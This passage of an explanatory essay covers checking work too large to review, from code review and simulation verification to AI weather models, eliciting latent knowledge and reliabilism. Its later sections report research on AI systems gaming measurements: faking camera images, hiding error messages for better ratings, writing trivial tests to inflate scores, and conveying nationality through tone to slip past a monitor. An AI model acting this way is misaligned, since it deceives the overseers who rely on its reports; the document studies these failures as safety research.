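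Version 1.4.0 still contained faults. *Bun v1.4.1* (jarred, 2026), released two weeks later, fixed at least 11 of its regressions. One made some network requests time out too early if the user had set a limit of four seconds or less. The release notes don't show how many of these faults came from the translation, and version 1.4.0 also contained many new features. A day later, *Bun v1.4.2* (dylan, 2026) fixed two more regressions, including at least one introduced in version 1.4.1.

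Early users mainly report faults they notice, such as crashes. If a program occasionally saves a slightly wrong number, the error may go unnoticed for years. Staged release is also of little use for a satellite, because engineers can't bring it back to replace the antenna.

### More code than people can review

Few companies translate a whole program at once, but AI can also overwhelm reviewers gradually. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company that told its engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The study measured output in pull requests, which are sets of proposed changes to a program, and covered 196,212 of them and 802 developers.

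By April 2026 the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. The total number of pull requests had more than tripled, but the number of reviewers had grown by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as much to review.

| Share of pull requests | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |
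| With a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |

The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes did not rise. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but these measures miss faults that nobody has found yet and code that will be hard to maintain. The company was unusually enthusiastic about AI, so other companies may get different results.

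Human review may have caught few serious faults, in which case the company lost little by reducing it. To find out, the company could have people carefully check a random sample of changes that only an AI tool had reviewed. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) recommends skipping review only after about 3/q checks without an error, where q is the highest acceptable error rate. A company that can accept one faulty change in 1,000 would need about 3,000 checks without an error. The sample of 300 molecules in the antibiotic example follows the same rule.

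The people checking must also be able to recognise the errors. In one experiment in *Counting the Bandages*, the instructions for 40 reviews put the drafts' error rate at 3% when it was 30%. The reviewer looked nothing up in 29 of those reviews, and wrong figures reached the client in 22.5% of the briefs. When the instructions gave the true rate, the reviewer looked something up in every review and no wrong figures reached the client.

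## How large simulations are verified and validated

Long before AI systems wrote code, engineers relied on computations too long for a person to review. Simulating the air around a wing can take billions of additions and multiplications, but aircraft designers, nuclear weapons laboratories and governments planning for climate change act on the results of simulations of this scale.

People who check simulations use "verification" narrowly, to mean checking whether a program solves its equations correctly. Validation means checking whether those equations are the right ones for the intended use. A program might perfectly solve the equations for an object falling through a vacuum and still be useless for predicting how a feather falls through air.

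### Refining the grid

A program can't calculate the flow of air at every point, so it divides the space into a grid of cells and calculates values for each one. Smaller cells give a more accurate solution but take longer. Suppose a team simulates air entering a jet engine and wants to know the pressure recovery, which is the share of the air's original pressure that remains when it reaches the engine. They run the program three times and halve the width of the cells each time:

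| Cell width | Pressure recovery | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 4 mm | 0.900 | |
| 2 mm | 0.960 | 0.060 |
| 1 mm | 0.975 | 0.015 |

Nobody knows the exact solution, but the changes show how quickly the error is shrinking. If the error is proportional to hᵖ, where h is the cell width, then each halving of h divides both the error and the change in the result by 2ᵖ. Here the second change is a quarter of the first, so p is 2, and engineers call the method second-order.

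Further halvings should add a quarter of 0.015, then a quarter of that, and so on, for a total of 0.005. The exact solution should therefore be about 0.980. This calculation is called Richardson extrapolation. To give an error band for the finest grid, engineers often use the grid convergence index, which Patrick Roache proposed in *Perspective*, a 1994 paper on reporting such tests:

1.25 × (0.015 / 0.975) / (2² − 1) ≈ 0.6%

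The 1.25 is a safety factor. NPARC Alliance's *Examining Spatial (Grid) Convergence* recommends raising it to 3 when engineers have run only two grids, since they can't tell from two results how fast the error is shrinking. It also works through a real engine inlet, where p was 1.79 although the method was second-order in theory. Uneven cells, shock waves and the treatment of turbulence may explain the difference. A much lower p could mean that the program has a bug or that the grids are still too coarse.

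Engineers can also choose an answer, called a manufactured solution, and test a program on a problem built to have that answer. Suppose a program solves equations of the form u″ + u³ = s(x), where u″ is the second derivative of u. The tester picks an answer, such as u = sin x, and substitutes it into the left-hand side, which gives s(x) = −sin x + sin³x. The program receives only this s(x) and the values of u at the edges. It should return sin x, with an error that shrinks at the expected rate as the grid gets finer. The chosen answer doesn't have to describe anything real, because the test only checks whether the program can solve the equation.

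Comparing separately written programs provides another check. In *Grid Convergence for Turbulent Flows*, Diskin, Thomas and colleagues (2015) ran three widely used programs from NASA and the German aerospace centre DLR on the flow around a standard wing section. As the grids became finer, the programs appeared to converge on the same solution. But all three used the same simplified equation for turbulence, so their agreement can't show whether that equation is accurate.

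### Comparing simulations with measurements

Engineers validate a simulation by comparing it with experiments, such as wind-tunnel tests. They need to check the numerical error first, because it can hide an error in the equations. Suppose the real inlet has a measured pressure recovery of 0.960. The simulation with 2 mm cells gives the same value, but only because two errors cancel. Solved accurately, the equations give 0.980, which is 0.020 too high, and the coarse grid lowers the result by 0.020. For another inlet, the two errors might add up instead.

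The experiment must also resemble the intended use. A simulation that matches measurements at low speed may fail near the speed of sound, where shock waves form. Modellers sometimes adjust uncertain quantities until a simulation fits the measurements, so they need other measurements to test its predictions.

### Certifying nuclear weapons without exploding them

The most direct way to validate a simulation of a nuclear weapon is to compare it with a test explosion, but the United States stopped these tests in 1992. According to a 2006 review by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, the weapons laboratories began developing a common method called quantification of margins and uncertainties in 2001 to certify weapons without tests.

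A modern warhead explodes in two stages, and the first has to release enough energy to set off the second. The real figures are secret, but suppose the second stage needs at least 5 units of energy and the laboratories' best estimate is that the first will release 8, which leaves a margin of 3. If the estimate could be wrong by 1.5, the margin is twice the uncertainty, which is reassuring. Now suppose that ageing parts lower the estimate to 7, and that a new experiment shows the estimate could be wrong by 2.5. The margin of 2 is now smaller than the uncertainty, so the laboratories would have to replace parts or find a way to reduce the uncertainty.

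JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, reviewed the method in 2005 and described such requirements as performance "gates". A weapon has to pass through all of them to work. In the era of test explosions, designers knew which designs were acceptable but could rarely say how close a design was to failing.

The laboratories combine simulations with data from past nuclear explosions and from experiments that stop short of one. Congress asked the National Research Council to evaluate their method, quantification of margins and uncertainties (QMU), because of concerns about how they used it. The National Academies' *Use of the QMU Methodology*, a chapter of the resulting 2009 report, calls it "a sound and valuable framework". The report also notes that QMU adds to the laboratories' other ways of assessing weapons rather than replacing them.

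The method's weak point is its estimate of uncertainty. If every simulation leaves out the same effect, the laboratories will underestimate the uncertainty, and the margin will look more adequate than it is. A test explosion could have exposed such a mistake, but by 2009 there had been none for 17 years, so nobody could measure how often the method accepted a weapon that would fail. Congress also wanted to know whether the method could certify a planned new design, the Reliable Replacement Warhead. Certifying a new design is harder because the old explosions provide less direct evidence about a weapon that differs from the ones tested.

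### The argument that validation is impossible

*Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* (Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz, 1994) argues that nobody can verify or validate a model of a natural system. In the paper, to "verify" a model is to establish that it is true, which takes more than checking that a program solves its equations. People can prove things about a closed system such as arithmetic because they know all its rules and inputs. Natural systems are open, which means that some of their inputs are unknown. A groundwater model, for example, depends on rock that nobody has drilled into.

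Their second argument is that different models can give the same results. Suppose the water level in a well falls by 2 metres a year. In one model, pumping lowers the level by 3 metres and rain raises it by 1. In another, pumping lowers it by 2 metres and no rain reaches the well. Both match the measurements, but if pumping doubles, the first model predicts a fall of 5 metres a year and the second a fall of 4.

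It is a logical fallacy to conclude that a model is true because its predictions came true, since a false model can make the same predictions. Oreskes and her colleagues accepted that agreement with observations can partly confirm a model. But they thought people can judge models only relative to one another, and that models are mainly useful for exploring ideas.

Practitioners usually reply that validation never meant proving a model true. Rykiel (1996) found that some ecologists called validation essential while others called it impossible, and proposed that a model is valid if it meets stated performance requirements for its intended use. By this standard, a groundwater model could be valid for predicting next year's water level under current pumping but not for deciding whether to double the pumping. This answers the objection to the word "validation", but people often want a model because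 they are planning something new, which past observations may not cover. Similarly, climate scientists can't yet check a simulation's projections for 2100, even if it matches the climate of the past century.

The philosopher Eric Winsberg argued in 2010 that modellers of complicated systems can't fully separate verification from validation, because they choose equations partly for how well a computer can solve them. For example, programs often can't handle the sudden jump in pressure at a shock wave, so modellers add an artificial viscosity that spreads the jump over several grid cells. No real fluid has this added viscosity, but the technique has worked in many simulations. Winsberg thought that this kind of past success justifies modellers in trusting such techniques, as experimenters trust their instruments. On his view, a simulation can deserve trust even if nobody can derive all its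 parts from accepted physics.

### Weather models with no equations to verify

Conventional weather models solve equations for the motion of the atmosphere. AI weather models are neural networks that learn from decades of past weather and contain no such equations, so they can't be verified by refining the grid. Forecasters have to judge them mainly by comparing their forecasts with the actual weather, which they can do every day.

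The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) has run an AI model, AIFS, alongside its physics model since February 2025. In July 2025 it added an ensemble version, which produces 51 slightly different forecasts to show the range of possible outcomes (ECMWF, 2025). *Forecast performance 2025* (Haiden and Chevallier) reports that AIFS's errors several days ahead are typically 5–15% smaller than the physics model's. AIFS is also better at predicting the paths of tropical cyclones, but worse at predicting their strength.

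A model can score well and still be physically wrong. The first version of AIFS made the large-scale circulation in which air rises in the tropics and sinks further from the equator too strong at the top of the atmosphere. Clare, Hahner and colleagues report in *Implementation of AIFS v2* that the second version corrected this, but that the improvement didn't translate directly into better scores. They recommend examining the physics of the forecasts as well as their scores.

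AIFS also depends on the physics model, which helps produce the estimate of current weather that each forecast starts from. After an update to the physics model changed its soil moisture values, AIFS began predicting patches of rain far from any real weather system. In its slides, ECMWF (2026) calls this "rain pox". In tests before another update, errors in AIFS's temperature forecasts rose by up to 20%. ECMWF trained the second version of AIFS on data from the updated physics model and introduced both on the same day in May 2026.

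### Forecasting weather that has never happened

AI weather models learn from the past, so they might fail when the weather breaks a record. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) tested this on data from 2018 and 2020 in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*. For 2020 alone, they counted 162,751 cases in which the temperature at a point on land was higher than any recorded there in the same month from 1979 to 2017.

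Most of the AI models were more accurate than HRES, ECMWF's single high-resolution physics forecast, on ordinary days, but HRES was more accurate on record-breaking heat, cold and wind at nearly all forecast lengths. The AI models tended to predict values that were not extreme enough, and their errors were larger when the weather broke the record by a wider margin.

Testing only the cases in which a record occurred favours a model that predicts too many records, because it never pays for false alarms. Zhang and colleagues therefore also examined cases in which a model had predicted a record, and HRES still came out ahead. But Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, later found that the ranking depends on how the score treats false alarms. For every 1,000 heat records in 2022, their figures imply these results:

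| Model | Records predicted | Records missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES (physics) | 531 | 469 | 990 |
| GraphCast (AI) | 301 | 699 | 298 |
| Aurora (AI) | 268 | 732 | 112 |
| Pangu-Weather (AI) | 184 | 816 | 182 |

If a missed record does as much harm as a false alarm, Aurora is the better choice. HRES is better if a miss does more than about 3.3 times as much harm as a false alarm, which seems likely when hospitals need to prepare for a deadly heatwave. Biegert and colleagues found that all four models contained roughly the same amount of information about records, though Pangu-Weather had somewhat less. Forecasters could therefore get more warnings from Aurora by issuing them whenever it predicts a temperature close to the record.

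The AI models in the table underpredict extremes partly because of how developers train them. Suppose tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to be 38°C or 42°C, and the record is 41°C. A model trained to minimise the average squared error of a single forecast should predict 40°C, even though there is a 50% chance of a record. An ensemble avoids this problem because half of its forecasts can show 42°C.

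*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared ensemble forecasts for 2022. Between 39% and 45% of heat records were hotter than every forecast in ECMWF's physics ensemble, compared with 9–17% for WeatherNext 2, an AI ensemble. Three days ahead, WeatherNext 2's Brier score for records was 24% better. This is good evidence that AI models can give useful warnings of record heat, but it covers only one year and doesn't extend to wind or rain.

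It was also hard to establish which records had really occurred. Forecasters usually compare predictions with a complete map of the weather, made by combining observations with a physics model. Two widely used maps contained 622,799 and 795,818 heat records for 2022, but only 317,268 appeared in both. WeatherNext 2 clearly beat the physics ensemble when judged against one map, but against the other the result depended on the score used and the time of day. WeatherNext 2 also did better when judged against measurements from 5,778 weather stations, by 10% for forecasts three days ahead and 19% for forecasts three and a half days ahead.

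*Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026) reviews 73 papers and concludes that physics models still generally do best at predicting record-breaking weather and the strength of very intense events. In one experiment it describes, an AI model trained without any strong tropical cyclones struggled to predict the strongest category. But two other AI models predicted the 2024 rainfall in Dubai up to eight days ahead, although that rainfall was about twice the heaviest in their training data for the region. They had probably learned from similar storms elsewhere. Combining AI with physics models gave some of the largest and most consistent improvements.

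### Using these methods on other AI outputs

Grid refinement works because engineers know which equations a program should solve and how its error should shrink as the grid gets finer. Nobody has such equations for a legal opinion or a treatment recommendation. A developer can give an AI system more computing time and check whether its answer stops changing, but that answer might still be wrong. There is no theory by which the error should fall by a fixed factor with each increase, so extrapolating from three answers would be guesswork.

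Comparing margins with uncertainties is easier to transfer to AI systems. If an AI system designs a bracket that has to carry 500 kg, engineers can require its estimated strength to exceed 500 kg by more than the possible error in the estimate. This method needs a measurable quantity and a known point of failure, which advice on a patient's treatment may not have. ECMWF's experience with soil moisture is relevant to almost any AI system, because it shows that a model can start to fail when another program changes its inputs, even if nobody has changed the model.

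The errors in an ordinary simulation also don't adapt to tests, but an AI system trained to pass a test may learn to exploit its gaps. Similarly, a program that searches through simulated designs may exploit mistakes in the simulation. If it chooses a strange wing because the simulation overrates it, measurements of ordinary wings are weak evidence about that wing. Simulating the wing again on a finer grid should expose a design that exploits numerical error. But if the design exploits a mistake in the turbulence equation, the finer grid will give the same wrong answer, as will any other program that uses the equation, so engineers would have to build the wing and measure it.

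## Judging an AI's output by what happens after it is used

A city can test an AI system's plan for reducing traffic jams even if nobody can follow the reasoning behind it. The city can adopt the plan, measure journey times for a year and keep the plan only if they fall. Engineers can measure a new wing in a wind tunnel before anyone flies on it, but the city has to test the plan in use because it can't build a second city to try it on.

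Adopting a plan across a whole city is a weaker test than a randomised trial, because the city can compare journey times only with those of earlier years.

### Four conditions

Judging an AI's output by its effects works only if the effects appear in time, people can recover from a failure, they can tell what caused the effects, and the measurements continue to reflect what actually happened.

The effects of using an AI's output can appear too late to help people judge it. Doctors began prescribing the synthetic hormone DES to pregnant women in the 1940s to prevent miscarriages. In 1971 researchers linked it to a rare vaginal cancer in some of the women's daughters, who were by then in their teens or early twenties. Doctors who judged the drug by whether the baby was born healthy could not have noticed this harm.

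Some failures are permanent. In 1935 Australian officials released cane toads in Queensland to eat beetles that damaged sugar cane. The toads did little to control the beetles, but they spread across northern Australia and poisoned many of the native animals that tried to eat them. The plan clearly failed, but nobody has found a way to remove the toads.

The cause of an effect can also be unclear. Crime fell sharply in New York in the 1990s after the police adopted new tactics, but it also fell in American cities that used different ones, and criminologists still disagree about how much the tactics helped. Ordinary variation can hide an effect too. Suppose a shop's weekly sales vary with a standard deviation of 10%, and an AI system's pricing plan raises them by 2%. The owner would need about 200 weeks of sales figures from before the change and 200 from after it for the rise to be twice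 its standard error.

Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognised an official emissions test and reduced pollution only during the test. On the road, some of them emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Regulators could have repeated the test thousands of times without noticing. Volkswagen's engineers cheated on purpose, but an AI system trained to get good measurements may learn to do something similar without anyone intending it.

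### A diamond and a camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report for the Alignment Research Center, explains this problem with an imaginary vault. An AI system controls the vault's machinery and has to protect a diamond from thieves. People can see inside only through a camera. Part of the system, the predictor, uses the camera's images so far to predict what the camera would show if the system carried out a given plan. People rate the predicted images, and the system searches for plans whose images they would rate highly.

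Suppose one plan for protecting a diamond locks the door before a thief arrives, and another lets the thief take the diamond, then puts a photograph of it in front of the camera. People rate the plans by the camera images, which look the same, so both plans get the same rating, and a search for highly rated plans may well choose the second. Training on more ratings doesn't help, because those ratings would also be based on the images.

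The owner could install more cameras that watch each other. Christiano and colleagues consider this sensible but don't want to rely on it, because a more capable system might find a plan that fools all the cameras.

Developers would prefer to ask the system what happened. If a thief takes a diamond and leaves a photograph of it in front of the camera, a predictor that correctly forecasts what the camera will show must somehow represent the photograph. This information is latent knowledge, meaning that the predictor has it but people can't see it in the image. Developers could add a component called a reporter, which uses the predictor's internal information to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?"

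People could train the reporter on simple cases in which they know what happened. But two very different reporters would do equally well on these cases. One, a direct translator, uses the predictor's internal information to determine where the diamond is. The other, a human simulator, predicts what a person looking at the images would believe.

| What happens | Camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
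|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in place | The diamond | Safe | Safe |
| A thief takes it | An empty pedestal | Stolen | Stolen |
| A thief takes it and leaves a clumsy fake | An obvious fake | Stolen | Stolen |
| A thief takes it and tampers perfectly with the camera | The diamond | Stolen | Safe |

People can't supply a correct answer for the last case, so they can train the reporter only on cases like the other three, where both kinds of reporter give the same answers. If people sometimes label a case wrongly, the human simulator scores better because it copies their mistakes.

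Christiano and colleagues looked for ways to get better labels. For example, one person could operate the vault, try to fool another person who is watching, and then say what really happened. Suppose the camera's software has 100 flaws that a person could find. The operator exploits flaw 9, but the observer checks only flaws 12, 17 and 90 and misses it. A reporter that imitates this observer would now get some answers wrong. But a reporter that checks all 100 flaws would get a perfect score and still miss an attack that uses physics no person knows. AI assistants could help people learn more physics, but training them to explain everything the predictor has learned might take far more resources than training the predictor did.

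The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes another proposal, which compares two worlds with identical camera images, one where the diamond is safe and one where it has been stolen. A human simulator has to give the same answer in both, so developers could reward reporters whose answers differ. However, a reporter could also earn this reward by reacting to an irrelevant difference between the worlds.

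Christiano and colleagues rejected a training method as soon as they found one plausible way for it to fail, so their arguments don't show how often training would produce a human simulator. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) have since proved that feedback on a system's behaviour can't guarantee an honest system, even if all the feedback is correct. The title overstates the theorem, which doesn't show that dishonesty is likely or cover methods that examine a system's internal workings.

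### Ratings from people who see only part of the work

People already rate AI assistants after seeing only part of what the assistants did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an assistant that tries to install software and gets an error. The assistant can leave the error message visible or redirect it to where the user won't see it.

Suppose a successful installation is worth 10 points and a failed one is worth nothing. A user who sees no error thinks there is an 80% chance that the installation worked, so the assistant gets an average rating of 8 points for hiding an error message and 0 for showing it. Training on these ratings would teach the assistant to hide errors.

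Lang and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, an assistant that learns the wrong behaviour from such ratings will make its work look better than it is, waste effort on impressing the user (for example, by filling the screen with needless detail), or both. Developers can sometimes correct for this if they know what the user saw and how the user interpreted it. In other cases, the ratings fit several goals, and developers can't tell which one the user has.

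### Can a detector recognise tampering?

Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, turned the problem into a test for language models. They built four datasets in which each example has a text, several measurements and a correct answer about whether the desired outcome happened. In a trusted set of simple examples, the measurements always match the correct answer. The remaining, untrusted examples include fake successes, where every measurement looks good but the outcome didn't happen. A detector has to tell these from real successes without seeing the correct answer for any untrusted example.

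One dataset consists of short Python programs in which a protector and a robber change the contents of a vault. Three measurements record whether the vault holds anything as shiny as a diamond, whether it holds anything as hard as one, and whether its printed description contains the word "Diamond". In one fake success, the robber removes the diamond, but all three measurements are still positive because the protector has added an equally hard rock and rewritten the code for the other two measurements. Of the untrusted training examples, 40% are real successes and 10% are fake ones.

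Another dataset has stories by GPT-4 about AI systems that must earn a certain profit. An auditor checks the bank's website, phones the bank and examines the transactions. In one story, the AI makes a fake bank website instead of earning the money. A third dataset uses computer programs and their test results. For example, a function that should add two numbers but doubles the first passes the tests 1 + 1 = 2 and 2 + 2 = 4. The last dataset, which the researchers call very artificial, asks whether a text meets a certain condition.

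Their most successful method used cases in which the measurements disagreed. If a thief hacks one of two cameras, for example, the mismatched images show that something is wrong. The researchers first trained a language model to predict the measurements. They then trained a small classifier, called a probe, on the model's internal numbers to distinguish the trusted examples from those with conflicting measurements. They hoped the probe would also recognise tampering that falsified every measurement.

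They compared this and other methods with simple baselines, such as training a model only on the trusted examples:

| Dataset | Result |
|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Four methods beat the baselines |
| Stories about profits | Three methods beat the baselines but were far from perfect |
| Text conditions | The tampering probe beat the baselines but did much worse than a probe trained on the correct answers |
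| Computer programs | No method beat the baselines |

The paper reports in one place that the four methods performed nearly as well on the diamond dataset as a probe trained on the correct answers, and in another that they did not.

Failed tampering left no strong evidence in the text and program datasets, which may explain the weaker results there. The researchers also wrote the tampering into the data in advance, so no AI system was trying to avoid detection. A system trained against the probe might learn to tamper without making the measurements disagree. The Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* had already described cases that could defeat methods based on extra sensors or on similarities between hidden and visible tampering.

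### Approving steps before seeing the results

AI agents have already gone to great lengths to find out how an evaluation would score them. One way to remove an agent's incentive to manipulate later scores is to reward it only for steps that a person considers useful in advance. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) tested this at Google DeepMind.

Ordinary reinforcement learning teaches an agent to choose the step that leads to the largest total reward from then until the end of the task:

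rₜ + rₜ₊₁ + rₜ₊₂ + …

MONA, which stands for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval", teaches it to maximise only

rₜ + aₜ

Here rₜ is the immediate reward, and aₜ is an overseer's judgement of how much the step will help later. The overseer makes this judgement without seeing what the step leads to. An agent trained this way gains nothing from preparing a trick that will raise its reward later, unless the overseer already approves of the preparation.

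One experiment used a computer game in which an agent pushes boxes around a grid. The agent earns 1 point for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 points per step. A camera ends the game when it detects a box falling in, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole. If the intended solution took 10 steps, it would earn 0.90 points. If blocking the camera and pushing in both boxes took 40, it would earn 1.60. Agents that learned to plan far enough ahead blocked the camera. The MONA agent pushed in a single box, as the researchers intended.

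The other two experiments used the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash. In one, the model wrote tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. It earned points for correct tests even if they covered little of the problem. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that all had the same answer, which a trivial program could pass. Its scores rose, but its programs did badly on tests the researchers had withheld. With MONA, the model earned lower scores but wrote better programs, although both methods used the same rewards. The researchers had initially told the model to program badly so that it had room to improve, which makes the size of the benefit hard to generalise.

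In the last experiment, the model rewrote loan applications without the applicant's nationality, then decided whether to grant each loan using only the rewritten text. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers made up the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time.

Ordinary training taught the model to convey nationality through its tone. It described a Welsh applicant with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113 as having a "very low debt-to-income ratio". When the researchers changed only the nationality to English, it wrote that the same figures left "very little disposable income". The monitor did not detect this. With MONA, the model's decisions were about as good as they could be without using nationality.

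The hidden signals returned when Farquhar and colleagues changed how they calculated approval. They had a fixed copy of the model finish each task, and approved the rewritten application if the copy made the right decision. The copy responded to the tone of the text, so the model learned to use tone again. MONA therefore works only if approval depends on what the overseer expects to happen rather than on the actual outcome.

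### When the best step looks pointless

Farquhar and colleagues admit that MONA would make it difficult, perhaps impossible, to learn a move like AlphaGo's move 37, because people did not see the point of it in advance. Suppose an overseer thinks an unusual move has a 45% chance of winning and an ordinary one 55%, but the unusual move's real chance is 60%. A program rewarded for the overseer's approval would learn to play the ordinary move, and would win five percentage points less often than with the unusual move, which it would have learned if rewarded for wins.

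Rewarding results is safe in Go because the rules determine who has won. Elsewhere, a puzzling plan may get an excellent score because it is brilliant or because it corrupted the score, and the overseer may be unable to tell which.

MONA doesn't limit a system to plans that people could have invented, since judging a plan is often easier than thinking of it, as with AlphaZero's bishop detour. An AI system could also explain its step before the overseer decides, but Farquhar and colleagues warn that this gives it a chance to win approval with a misleading argument.

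The overseer could instead ask a research team or a prediction market, where people bet on what will happen. But bettors who noticed the hidden signals in the loan experiment would predict a high score, and the overseer might unknowingly approve the trick.

Approval doesn't prevent cheating within a single step either. In the programming experiment, the model could have written a program that just stored the answers to its own tests. Developers have to divide the work into steps small enough for the overseer to judge. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the AI systems of the time; they thought better monitoring would be enough.

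### Small trials and surprise inspections

People's expectations are often wrong. A panel of doctors would probably have approved encainide and flecainide, two heart drugs that a trial later showed to be harmful.

Most institutions judge experts at least partly by results. A company's directors may not follow their engineers' reasoning, but they can see whether the factory produces more. If they rejected every proposal they couldn't follow, they would lose much of the benefit of employing experts.

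Small, reversible trials make it safer to judge an AI's output by its results. The city could try the traffic plan at 20 of its 200 junctions, chosen at random, and keep the old settings ready to reload. If the plan made traffic worse, the harm would be limited, and comparing those junctions with the rest would help separate the plan's effect from the effects of weather and holidays. A chain with 400 shops could try the pricing plan in half of them. In one week, it would learn as much as the owner of a single shop could from 200 weeks before the change and 200 after.

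Small trials can mislead when effects spread, as when traffic moves to junctions outside the trial. Small trials also don't make slow effects appear sooner. Some plans can't be tried safely on any scale. If a plan involves introducing toads, for example, even a few that escape can breed.

A small trial also does not prevent an AI system from tampering with the measurements. The vault's owner could deter tampering by inspecting the diamond in person on random days. Suppose the AI system earns 1 point whenever the camera shows a diamond and nobody inspects the vault, and the owner inspects it 5% of the time. To make tampering lose points on average, the owner would have to deduct more than 19 points each time an inspection reveals it. This works only if the owner can recognise a fake diamond and can tolerate losing a real one before the next inspection.

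People can also combine the two approaches, judging steps that are easy to reverse by their results and requiring advance approval for the others. The city could let the AI system adjust how long each light stays green and judge the changes by journey times. But an engineer should have to approve any plan to remove the brief pause when all the lights are red, even if the system predicts that traffic would flow better without it.

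## Trusting a source for its record of being right

Suppose the city has adopted ten of the AI system's traffic plans, and journey times fell after each one. Officials may want to adopt the eleventh without a trial, even though nobody can follow the reasoning behind it. They would be relying on the system's track record, which is how often it has been right in cases that people could score.

### Reliabilism and the clairvoyant

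Philosophers disagree about whether a source's reliability is enough to justify a belief. Alvin Goldman argued in 1979 that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs, a theory called process reliabilism. On this view, the believer doesn't have to know why the process is reliable, or even that it is. A child who recognises her mother's face has a justified belief, though she knows nothing about how vision works.

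Laurence BonJour objected in 1980 with the story of Norman, a perfectly reliable clairvoyant who has no evidence that clairvoyance is possible or that he has it. Norman's power leads him to believe, correctly, that the President is in New York. BonJour thought the belief irrational, because as far as Norman can tell it is only a hunch. Goldman later replied that Norman should have distrusted the belief, since he had no evidence that people can know things this way.

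A hospital that buys a diagnostic program and never compares its answers with later findings is in Norman's position, however accurate the program is. But suppose Norman writes down his next 300 beliefs about where the President is, checks each one in the newspaper and finds them all correct. He still can't explain his power, but he now has a reason to trust it, so BonJour's objection no longer applies. How strong that reason is depends on how much 300 correct answers can show.

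### Depending on other people

People often rely on experts whose evidence they can't assess. In 1985 the philosopher John Hardwig discussed a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done or checked all the work. He argued that it can be more rational to defer to an expert than to think for oneself. In 1991 he added that this requires trust in the expert's honesty as well as competence.

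Koskinen argues in *We Have no Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science* that this account does not work for opaque AI systems, because people can properly trust only those who can take responsibility for what they claim. A physicist who invents data can lose her job and reputation, but a neural network has neither. A company can take responsibility for its AI system, but its engineers may understand a particular answer no better than the user does.

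### Computational reliabilism

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, adapted Goldman's theory to computer simulations. They hold that researchers can be justified in believing the result of a reliable simulation even if no person could follow all its steps. Unlike Goldman, they also expect researchers to give reasons for thinking that the simulation is reliable. They list four sources of such reasons:

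- verification and validation, which engineers use to check simulations
- robustness analysis, which tests whether differently built models give the same result
- a history of successful and unsuccessful uses
- expert knowledge

Durán and Formanek think expert knowledge is weak on its own and that verification and validation are stronger, but they don't offer a way to measure how much each adds.

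Each of these sources needs support of its own. For example, a simulation of how neighbourhoods become segregated may give worthless results if its supposedly random starting positions follow a pattern. Researchers therefore need a reason to trust the program that generates the random numbers, and perhaps also the tests of that program. Durán and Formanek admit they can't say where this chain ends. Users of proof assistants face the same problem, and try to keep the trusted base small.

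Durán later extended the theory from simulations to algorithms more generally. *Who is afraid of black box algorithms* (2021) applies it to medicine and reaches much the same conclusion as the philosopher Alex John London.

Humphreys objected that a single terrible mistake can make people stop calling an algorithm reliable. Suppose a program that identifies suspects from photographs is right in 99,999 cases out of 100,000, but its one mistake sends an innocent person to prison. That mistake hardly changes the success rate. Durán has defended reliabilism against this objection. A reliabilist can consistently say that the program is still reliable, but that doesn't settle whether the police should arrest anyone based on its answer alone.

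Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, argue that the success rate people require should rise with the harm an error could do, and that reliability depends on the user as well as the program. In one example, a rescue robot maps radiation for the police. The map is designed for radiation from solid objects, so an officer who doesn't know this could misread it in a contaminated laboratory. If the robot labels an object "door, 100%", an inexperienced officer may treat the label as certain, but someone who knows the system's limits will be more careful.

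Few users can assess all this for themselves, so Schmidt and Blatt want independent certifiers to do it. The certifiers would need a description of the system's main parts, how they interact and what problems the developers expect. Schmidt and Blatt think people need to know at least this much about how a system works to anticipate its errors, so they don't believe reliabilism can avoid the demand for transparency altogether.

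### Neither an instrument nor an expert

Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, thinks scientists can be justified in trusting neural networks, but not by good test results alone. The record of neural networks in general is little help, because nobody has counted all the failed attempts to train one. A particular network's record is more relevant, but training can produce several networks that score equally well on a test and then behave very differently in use.

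Scientists have reasons besides a track record to trust their instruments. A thermometer works because mercury expands when heated. Seventeenth-century astronomers couldn't fully explain how their telescopes magnified, but they could rely on a lens to bend light the same way each time. A simulation doesn't depend on such a physical process, but people know which equations it solves and why the method works. Duede argues that neural networks offer neither reason for trust, because no physical process ties a network's output directly to the thing it describes, and people can't state the general rules it has learned.

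He also doesn't think scientists can trust a network as they would an expert, because an expert's reliability depends on having good reasons for a claim. He concludes that trust in AI needs a new kind of justification.

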